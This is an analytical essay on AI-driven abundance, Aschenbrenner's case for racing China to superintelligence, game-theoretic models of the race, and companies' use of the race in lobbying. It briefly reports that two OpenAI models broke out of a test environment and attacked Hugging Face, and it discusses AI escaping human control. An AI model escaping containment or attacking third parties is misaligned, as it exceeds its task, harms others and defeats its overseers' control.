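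By October 2025 Altman's predictions were much more modest. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Altman expected healthcare to get cheaper because AI would find cures for diseases that doctors can now only manage at great expense. Altman would be "very disappointed" if food prices weren't down within a decade, but thought AI had no direct way of making housing cheaper any time soon. Altman's 2021 example of a robot-built house assumed that the owner already had the land. Land and planning permission stay scarce even if builders improve, and they make up more of a house's price as everything else gets cheaper.

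Energy is also scarce. Altman told Cowen that electricity most limited the supply of computing, and that the short-term answer was natural gas, with fusion and solar power later. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman still named chips and electricity as the main physical obstacles to abundant intelligence.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Near the end of the 2025 essay, Altman promises "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase goes back to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in New York in September 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Household electricity is still metered 72 years later. Strauss also expected an end to famine and much longer lives, so his speech resembles what AI companies promise today. People still argue about whether he meant ordinary nuclear reactors or fusion, which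 the United States was then researching in secret.

Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, so cheap fuel didn't make the electricity cheap. Customers mostly pay for the power station and the wires that reach their homes. AI has the same problem, since a single query costs almost nothing but somebody has to pay for the chips, the buildings and the training. Altman answers that robots will build the data centres, so his promise of abundance depends heavily on robots, which are much further behind than chatbots.

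Even if the robots arrive, a price "near the cost of electricity" isn't too cheap to meter, because power companies meter electricity. Altman also told Cowen that people will always want more computing if it gets cheaper. If so, the total bill could rise even if the price of each task fell sharply.

### What has to go right

Altman attaches several conditions to this promise, some of them easy to miss. He puts one in brackets when he writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. If governance fails, AI might design cheap housing that nobody has permission to build, or cures that health systems don't pay for.

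Altman's plan starts with alignment, which means making sure AI systems reliably do what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misalignment is social media feeds, which exploit people's short-term impulses at the expense of what they would prefer on reflection. Mowshowitz objects that these feeds are aligned with the companies that run them, and that everyone knows how to make them better for users and why nobody does. Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a bigger worry, that developers won't be able to align superintelligence with any goal at all. The rest of Altman's economic argument would then fail, because the robots and data centres could produce enormous wealth that doesn't benefit people.

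Once alignment is solved, Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". In a 2024 essay, he warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a resource that people fight wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people". Siegler thought this call for more computing was the real substance of the essay, buried under the larger vision. OpenAI also needed more computing for its business. More data centres would help lower the price of using AI without changing who owns it.

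Mowshowitz thinks these two aims conflict. If billions of people have their own superintelligence and a lot of freedom in how they use it, their systems can't all act on what humanity collectively wants unless somebody decides what that is and enforces it. Altman leaves this to "broad bounds" that society will set. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone with this much power would share it, and how sharing it with other countries fits with talk of America winning a race.

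Altman also assumes that people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. But a weaver who lost work to a loom could learn a job that no machine could do, whereas superintelligence could presumably do the new job too. Altman replies that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't much care about machines, and he told Cowen that top chess players still want to beat the human across the board. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from chess, where a person working with a computer could for a while beat a computer alone, until the person stopped adding anything. Both are right about chess. It still has human champions, but very few people make a living from it.

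### Forecasts that came true

Altman's dated forecasts about what AI can do look good so far. In 2021 he predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they now do both. The 2025 essay predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". In October 2025 Altman told Cowen that GPT-5 had shown only a glimmer of new science, in "very tiny things", and that GPT-6 might really be able to do it. If anything, the essay's forecast for 2026 was too cautious, since OpenAI's proof about fluid flow solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that September. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman admitted that he had not expected this so soon.

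The next forecast, that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, isn't due yet, and the word "may" makes it hard to prove wrong. It matters more for abundance than the forecast about insights, because abundance requires physical work, such as mining minerals, that insights alone can't replace.

Altman's claim that the singularity has begun is harder to check. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026, days after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) rejects the claim. So does Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), who pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could shut them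 down. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the singularity arrives gradually while life looks normal, Altman can count every new capability as a sign of it.

### Who gets the gains

Even if Altman is right about what AI can do, that doesn't settle who will benefit. Altman wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. That would make goods cheaper, but it would also lower the wages of people who do that work. Suppose prices halve while a worker's income falls by 80%. The worker can then buy only 40% as much as before, although the economy as a whole may be producing more than ever. Someone who lives on shares in AI companies would benefit from both higher income and lower prices. Altman accepted this at the time and warned that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

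Higher productivity doesn't automatically raise pay. Altman wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and the economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't have risen as much. Mowshowitz, half-joking and crediting an AI model, answered that pay depends on bargaining and lags by years, so they might get a rise of 10%.

By 2026 some of the biggest gains had gone to investors and a few specialists. One investment firm, Sound Ventures, turned $435 million into a stake in Anthropic worth $7 billion, according to Fortune, and Google's deal with Mechanize valued a small staff very highly. Access to AI has spread much more widely. Altman told Cowen in October 2025 that a tenth of the world's people would use ChatGPT that week. They benefit from it, often for free, even if their incomes don't rise. But a free assistant doesn't replace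 the wages of someone who has lost a job to it. None of these figures measures wages or prices across the whole economy, so they can't show whether most people are better or worse off.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman foresaw a "painful adjustment" and a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might plummet. GDP can fall without people becoming poorer, because free goods add nothing to it. But deflation makes mortgages harder to repay, because the debt stays the same while wages fall.

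### What the public would decide

In the 2025 essay, Altman never asks whether anyone should build superintelligence. He infers the timing from the curve of technological progress and writes that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building "a brain for the world". The public's remaining role is to help decide the broad bounds within which people may use superintelligence, and Altman writes that the sooner the world starts this conversation, the better. Mowshowitz complains that Altman puts off joining that conversation himself.

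The writer Matt Yglesias wanted to know which policies Altman had in mind when he predicted that a richer world could consider ideas it never could before. Mowshowitz partly defends Altman, arguing that naming painful trade-offs before they are unavoidable only invites attack. But in 2021 Altman had already proposed a policy that addresses the problem of wages far more definitely than anything in "The Gentle Singularity". Each year, an American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies in shares and 2.5% of the value of private land in cash, and distribute both to every adult citizen. After ten years, roughly a fifth of each company would have passed from its original owners to the public.

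OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper that Goldman (2026) describes as rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day. According to Fortune (2026), the proposals included higher taxes on capital gains, lower taxes on wages and a public wealth fund. The paper invited people to choose among such ideas "through the democratic process", and OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June. Goldman reported that critics saw the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism", and Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, thought the paper was partly an advertisement. It may be, but a higher tax on capital gains would cost OpenAI's investors money if Congress passed it. The offer begins "As we move toward superintelligence", so the democratic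 process would follow the decision to build superintelligence.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues differently from Altman but leaves the public in much the same position. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he criticises unnamed rivals who want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". Meta would instead give everyone their own superintelligence, probably through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Zuckerberg says it is an open question what people will direct superintelligence towards. A year later he was more explicit that its existence is not an open question, writing that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", as Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported.

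Zuckerberg's version offers more to people who want to do things for themselves, but it doesn't solve the problem of income. If everyone has an equally capable assistant, owning one gives nobody an advantage, and the money goes to whoever owns what is still scarce, including chips and land. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is valuable. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit.

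### What Altman has said since

Altman's tone changed during the summer of 2026. On the July podcast he still called the singularity "hugely positive" and argued that whenever people have traded freedom for safety, they have lost in the long run. In early September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Two weeks later he told Fortune that the Hugging Face attack had been OpenAI's biggest wake-up call and that the company must be willing to pause.

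*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he applied this even to a risk of 0.1%, and said that companies shouldn't train a model without a very strong case that people can control it. In the 2025 essay, alignment was the first step of a plan for a takeoff that had already begun. Under the new standard, alignment is a condition for going further, and a company can stop the takeoff.

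In 2025 Altman cited the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people adapt to new kinds of work. He later used it as a warning at the UN, where he contrasted a "new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" with a "new Industrial Revolution of upheaval and disarray" and asked for international standards to bring about the first. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Koopman (2026), who runs the Abundance Institute, thinks this gets history backwards. Koopman points out that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, while the share of English children who die before the age of five has fallen from one in three around 1800 to about one in 200 today. Koopman fears that regulation would let today's AI companies decide what others may create, like the princes who paid for Renaissance art.

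The danger to competition is real, and OpenAI could well gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a comparison between 1800 and today leaves out how long the people who lost their trades waited for the benefits. Koopman also credits democracy and individual rights, not just machines, with spreading the gains of the Industrial Revolution.

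## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for beating China to superintelligence

Altman hopes no single country will control superintelligence, but Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that one will, at least at first, and thinks the survival of democracy depends on which one. He worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June, Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that is still the fullest statement of the race claim.

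He also had a financial interest in his forecast. When the essays came out, Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes the fund as his response to being fired. According to a course page at Aalborg University, the fund is called Situational Awareness LP and has more than $1.5 billion. A fund like this gains when investors believe that AI will advance quickly, whether or not they worry about China. So his financial interest is a better reason to check his timeline than to doubt his fears about Beijing.

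### From AGI to a race

Aschenbrenner's argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is near. Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, and expected the four years to 2027 to bring a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to a preschooler turning into a clever high-school student. That made AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027.
2. Superintelligence will follow quickly. Once AI can do AI research, a company can run millions of automated researchers day and night, and they might make ten years of progress in one.
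3. The first country to hold superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The Chinese Communist Party will make an extraordinary effort to get there first, once it "wakes up" to AGI.
5. If the Party wins, its rule could become permanent and spread to everybody else.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its democratic allies must win the race to superintelligence, and by a wide enough margin that they can slow down at dangerous moments.

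Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI have held up well so far, and even opponents of racing accept many of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI may already be speeding up its own development, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. Most of the disagreement is about how governments would behave while superintelligence is being developed and what they would do with it.

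Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory could make dictatorship permanent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay in the series about China, he writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes. Past dictators, he argues, needed soldiers and policemen, who could refuse an order or join a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could use robots that always obey and lie detectors that nearly always work, so nobody could ever remove him. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help somebody become a dictator in the United States.

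### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, each year of lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be about as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

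Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Nobody knows who is right. The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology wins conventional battles, but it isn't evidence about whether better technology could disarm a nuclear power.

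Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead, which would be hard to keep. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. Rivals can shorten a lead by training their own systems on a leading model's answers or by stealing the model. On a common five-level security scale, most observers put AI companies at level two or three, but keeping out a determined state requires level five.

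Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger. He wrote in 2024 that American labs were so careless about security that China could steal their key ideas, and he wanted them to improve it at once. His case for racing China therefore depends on the labs keeping their secrets, because otherwise faster American progress mostly speeds up China's progress too.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could still give one country a large lead before others could copy its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an explosion is also when people are most likely to lose control of AI, and a country that has lost control of its superintelligence has no advantage. That's a good reply to a government that expects to dominate the world, but a government that fears a rival would still have reason to worry, because the rival might get lucky and keep control.

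### Whether China is racing

China competes in AI. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States is in two races with China, the familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage and another to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar distinction. They define a country as racing only if its main aim in developing advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else, so a country could sell more AI than any other without racing.

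The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" plan that aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) also emphasises spreading AI through the economy. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (November 2026) illustrated the policy with robot arms in factories and driverless trucks in mines. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China concentrates less on the largest models and more on building AI into the physical economy, "by choice or by necessity". If China is holding back only because it lacks chips, it may start racing as soon as it has them.

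China's AI spending and computing power also suggest that it isn't making an all-out effort. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Microsoft alone was planning to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

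Aschenbrenner expected China to close this gap. He estimated that in 2024 Huawei's best AI chip was only two or three times worse value than Nvidia's, and he thought China had a reasonable chance of making such chips in large numbers within a few years. He also pointed out that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China still has that advantage in power, but it has had more trouble making chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the administration's export rules, so he had an interest in saying this. He also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, because it wants to develop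 its own. If China's government thought a few months could decide the future of the world, it would probably buy every chip it could get.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, found no evidence in China's public statements, its investment or the way it concentrates its resources that it was racing to AGI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his view, some of them sincerely believe it and others may exaggerate the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

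That conclusion has become harder to defend about Chinese companies than about the Chinese government. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported in October 2025 that Alibaba's chief executive had promised a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" in a keynote speech, and that the company's shares had soared. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, only about four months after OpenAI introduced the first one. By August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 was the world's largest downloadable model, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

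Chinese labs also want AI that improves itself, which Aschenbrenner argues is the step from AGI to superintelligence. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November 2026, TMTPost's *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* described a Chinese agent that rewrote a core piece of DeepSeek's software without human help and made it 9.8% faster. American labs began with similar work, though a gain of that size won't set off an intelligence explosion by itself. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

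Aschenbrenner could fairly say that none of this refutes him, because he predicted what China would do once it recognized the importance of superintelligence, and in 2024 he thought it hadn't yet. But he gave no date for that recognition, which makes his prediction hard to disprove. He expected the same things to convince Beijing and Washington, such as AI that automates software engineering and soaring revenues. Much of that has now happened, and by the end of 2026 the Chinese state still hadn't announced anything like a national project to build superintelligence. It might have a secret one, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't seem to be racing "in public".

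### "Intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and the article didn't call for a slowdown.

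Chinese state media had already published similar warnings from individual scientists. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who worried that superintelligence might be malevolent and argued that safety should come first.

The *Qiushi* article supports two opposite interpretations. China's leaders may be recognizing the stakes of the race, as Aschenbrenner predicted, since a party that believes in an intelligence explosion can also see what it would mean to come second. Or they may be recognizing a danger that the United States shares, which would make an agreement easier. Aschenbrenner considered the second possibility and rejected it because he thought any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently.

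### The Trump–Xi talks

The two governments had started talking about AI by then. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese version of the agreement calls the talks the "AI Dialogue".

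Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither claim appears in Xinhua's account, so it isn't clear how much China thinks it has agreed to.

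Both governments kept competing throughout. On the day the *Qiushi* article appeared, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

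The United States and China can agree on how they use AI while they compete to build it. An agreement about superintelligence would need to limit how powerful AI may become, and nobody has yet reported that they discussed such a limit. Their next chance to discuss one is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### When a belief in a race creates one

A simple game shows why it matters so much whether each country thinks the other is racing. Suppose the United States and China each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome to the United States, and China's values mirror them.

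| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 4, or 2 if racing alone is dangerous | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs for one version of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so the United States should race whatever it thinks China will do. China reasons in the same way, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

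Suppose that racing is dangerous even for a country that races alone, perhaps because it may lose control of what it builds, and that this danger cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. The United States then does better by holding back if China holds back, but still does better by racing if China races. Its right choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that China holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is more than 50%.

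If each government thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing is worth 1.6, so both hold back. If somebody then persuades Washington that the chance is only 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the United States starts to race. China sees this and races as well, because racing is now worth 1 to it and holding back 0. Everyone in Washington who warned about a Chinese race then seems to have been right.

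This is Merton's example of the two nations that expect a war, with numbers added. It also meets Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling claim, because a different belief would have led to a different result. In the version where racing alone is worth 4, both countries would have raced whatever they believed, so the warning would have been correct but not self-fulfilling. So before calling the race claim self-fulfilling, its critics have to show that winning alone would be worth less than holding back together.

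The two sides disagree about this. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country that wins alone gets to shape the future, so he would presumably put that outcome at 4 or higher. He also thinks that losing to China would be a catastrophe, far worse than 0. If holding back alone is worth −4 and racing alone is still worth only 2, the United States needs to be more than 83% sure that China will hold back before it does so itself. On these numbers, someone who accepts everything the critics say about the dangers of racing could still reasonably want to race.

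Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the numbers in the other direction. They first lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is uncertain, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant choice. This is barely true, since racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case is stronger when they raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, arguing that countries which cooperate can solve more of their shared problems. A country then needs to be only a little over 33% sure that its rival will hold back. They warn that readers should take only the order of the numbers seriously, but the percentages depend on the exact values, so a real government can't use them to work out how much trust it needs.

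They also leave open whether human extinction would be worse than losing to a rival. If so, both countries racing might be worth less than 0, and a country should hold back even if it is certain the other will race. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, made a similar point in a May 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully. If one person sprints because somebody else might, the ice may break under all of them. In an ordinary arms race the side with more weapons is at least safer than the side with fewer, but being ahead doesn't protect a sprinter if the ice breaks.

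The game ignores the fact that governments can observe each other and change their decisions, that companies do most of the building, and that a country can race a little or a lot. These simplifications matter less than they seem to, because a country can use what it observes to correct a mistaken belief before both countries are racing at full speed.

### The dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers. The United States might lose to China, the race might start a war, or AI might escape human control, in which case both countries lose. They think the third is by far the worst and the one that international relations scholars have most often left out.

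Racing makes it harder to keep control of AI partly because it leaves less time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of AI progress. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that such systems can do some of the safety research themselves. That may well be true of technical work, but powerful AI can do less to speed up passing laws or negotiating with China. A race also rewards secrecy, so the public would know less about the risks that companies were taking.

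Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of superintelligence seriously, and gives it as another reason to race. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety in the middle of an intelligence explosion and still be ahead, while one with a two-month lead couldn't pause at all. This is his best answer to people who want America to slow down, because the country in front is most able to do so.

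This only works if the leader actually uses its lead to pause. A government that has raced for years because a few months could be decisive will find it hard to give up six. It won't know exactly how far behind its rival is, and it will always have a reason to keep going until stopping is safer. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it talks about AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. Trump's talk of guardrails in November is weak evidence to the contrary.

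Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning. China would accept safety rules, and in return America would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits. He compares this with how the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to get other countries to give up the bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to wait quietly until it had lost. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. They admit it's hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and the people in a data centre seem to be doing nothing dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

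People who favour racing see a military danger in holding back too, because a country's weapons could stop deterring anyone if it falls behind. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first as superintelligence approaches. His critics see the same danger but disagree with him about which policy makes it worse. If he is right that a lead of months would be decisive, the danger is greatest for a country that is slightly behind and for the country it might attack.

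### Whether an agreement could hold

Aschenbrenner calls a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" because cheating would be too tempting. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons. If one had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it, so neither had much to gain by cheating. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to build a handful could threaten everybody. He cites the naval treaties after the First World War as an example of limits that failed while technology was changing quickly, and adds that climate agreements have done badly at what should be an easier task.

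Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that training the most advanced AI still takes enormous data centres, which are relatively easy to watch. Inspectors would only have to notice cheating early enough for other countries to respond, for instance with severe sanctions, before the cheater got far ahead. In terms of the game, inspections make each country surer that the other is holding back, and sanctions make racing alone less attractive. But they concede that inspectors could learn secrets that neither country wants to share, and that better algorithms will eventually let people build powerful AI with much less hardware. An agreement that relies on counting data centres may therefore work for only some years, though those years could still be valuable if researchers used them to find out how to control superintelligence.

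Another objection is that China wouldn't keep its word. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China wouldn't steal commercial secrets by hacking, and three years later a senior official of the US National Security Agency accused it of breaking the promise. Aschenbrenner mentions the suppression of Hong Kong, whose freedoms China had guaranteed by treaty until 2047. But in 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, and it hasn't announced a test since, although American officials have accused it of holding secret ones. Broken promises are a good reason to insist on inspections, but they don't justify refusing any agreement that includes them. The United States negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union without trusting it.

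China has reasons to distrust the United States too. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance quotes Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, as observing that three American administrations in a row have treated China as their most important rival in AI. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, says the idea that China would keep going if the United States slowed down is "complete BS". Nobody can be that sure how China would respond, because the United States has never tried slowing down.

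Two other proposals need less trust. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that each country should threaten to sabotage any project by the other that came close to superintelligence. Neither would then have much reason to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but they worry that once data centres became too secure to hack, the only threat left would be missiles, and a government might fire them because of false intelligence about a project that didn't exist.

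The other proposal is to share safety research freely. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Countries could share safety research without a treaty, and it would help even if both sides kept racing.

### The price of being careful

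Many people use the race claim to argue against ordinary safety rules at home, rather than against treaties, saying that these rules would let China win. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the rules then under discussion, such as testing models and publishing safety plans, would add only about 1% to the cost of training a model. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, that would reduce its advantage to about 9.9 times. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1% amounts to less than two days of progress.

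The estimate covers only light rules. A law that made companies wait months for permission to release a model would cause a much longer delay, and a pause would delay them for as long as it lasted. Measuring compliance in money also misses some of the delay, since a company's best researchers may spend time on compliance that they would have spent on the next model. But even if Alexander's estimate is ten times too low, the rules would set the United States back by only about two weeks. Decisions about which chips to sell to China probably affect the lead much more.

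Aschenbrenner wants America to have a lead partly so that it has time to be careful, so someone can believe his whole argument and still support most of the safety rules that people have proposed. Of the four choices, he treats whether to build superintelligence as settled, because he thinks China would build it if America didn't. He thinks the United States and its allies should build it, and he expects the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Dario Amodei has proposed a similar alliance of democracies. Aschenbrenner leaves the timing slightly open, since the leader may pause for safety. The winner would set the terms for everyone else, including the countries that never entered the race.

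## How companies used the race with China in fights over regulation

Aschenbrenner wants America to get far enough ahead of China that it can take the time to be careful. Companies have mostly drawn the opposite conclusion from the race, telling lawmakers that rules the companies dislike would let China catch up.

OpenAI made this argument at length in March 2025, in a 15-page reply to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the reply. He wrote that American companies were approaching AGI, that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed how narrow America's lead had become. He then made five sets of requests and gave a reason involving China for each.

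### OpenAI's five requests

| What OpenAI asked for | The reason involving China |
|---|---|
| **State laws:** protect companies that join a voluntary federal programme from state rules on the security of advanced models | States can enforce their rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| **Exports:** promote American AI in most of the world, keep advanced chips from China, and get other countries to ban Huawei's chips | China will otherwise spread its own AI, partly through the Belt and Road, its programme of investment in foreign infrastructure |
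| **Copyright:** let companies train AI on copyrighted works without permission | Chinese developers will use those works anyway |
| **Data centres:** help to finance them, and approve them and their power lines faster | China can marshal money and energy quickly, and investors will otherwise fund projects that its government backs |
| **Government use:** buy AI faster, and pay for custom models for national security | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military |

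The export request is the most closely tied to China, since the US government can't keep advanced chips from China without export controls. But much of the request is openly a sales plan. Lehane describes the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and wants to lift the limits on how much computing power friendly countries can buy. That would help American AI spread, but with more chips abroad, smugglers would also have more chances to divert them.

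The case for data centres is good on electricity, because China builds power stations much faster than America does. Lehane notes that an American transmission line can take ten years or more. He is less convincing when he says that hundreds of billions of dollars will go to projects shaped by the Communist Party if America doesn't move fast. An investor who can't get a permit in Ohio could build in Canada or Norway instead.

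Government use of AI matters a great deal for the armed forces and much less for the rest of government. Lehane complains that federal security approval for software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. The complaint is fair, but slow approval at a pensions office won't enable China to build AGI. Lehane also shifts from a race to build AGI to a race to use AI as widely as possible, which a country could lose while still building the best models.

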